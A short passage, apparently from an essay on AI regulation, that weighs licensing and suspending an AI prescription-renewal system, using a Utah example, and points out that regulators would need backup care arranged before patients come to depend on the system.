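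If an AI system needed a licence, regulators could suspend it. Suspension would protect patients from a faulty AI as it does from a dangerous doctor, and the lost income would give the company a reason to prevent errors. But a suspended doctor's patients can usually see a colleague. If Utah suspended a system that renewed prescriptions for half the state, all those patients would immediately need another way to get their drugs. Regulators would have to arrange one before patients came to depend on the system.
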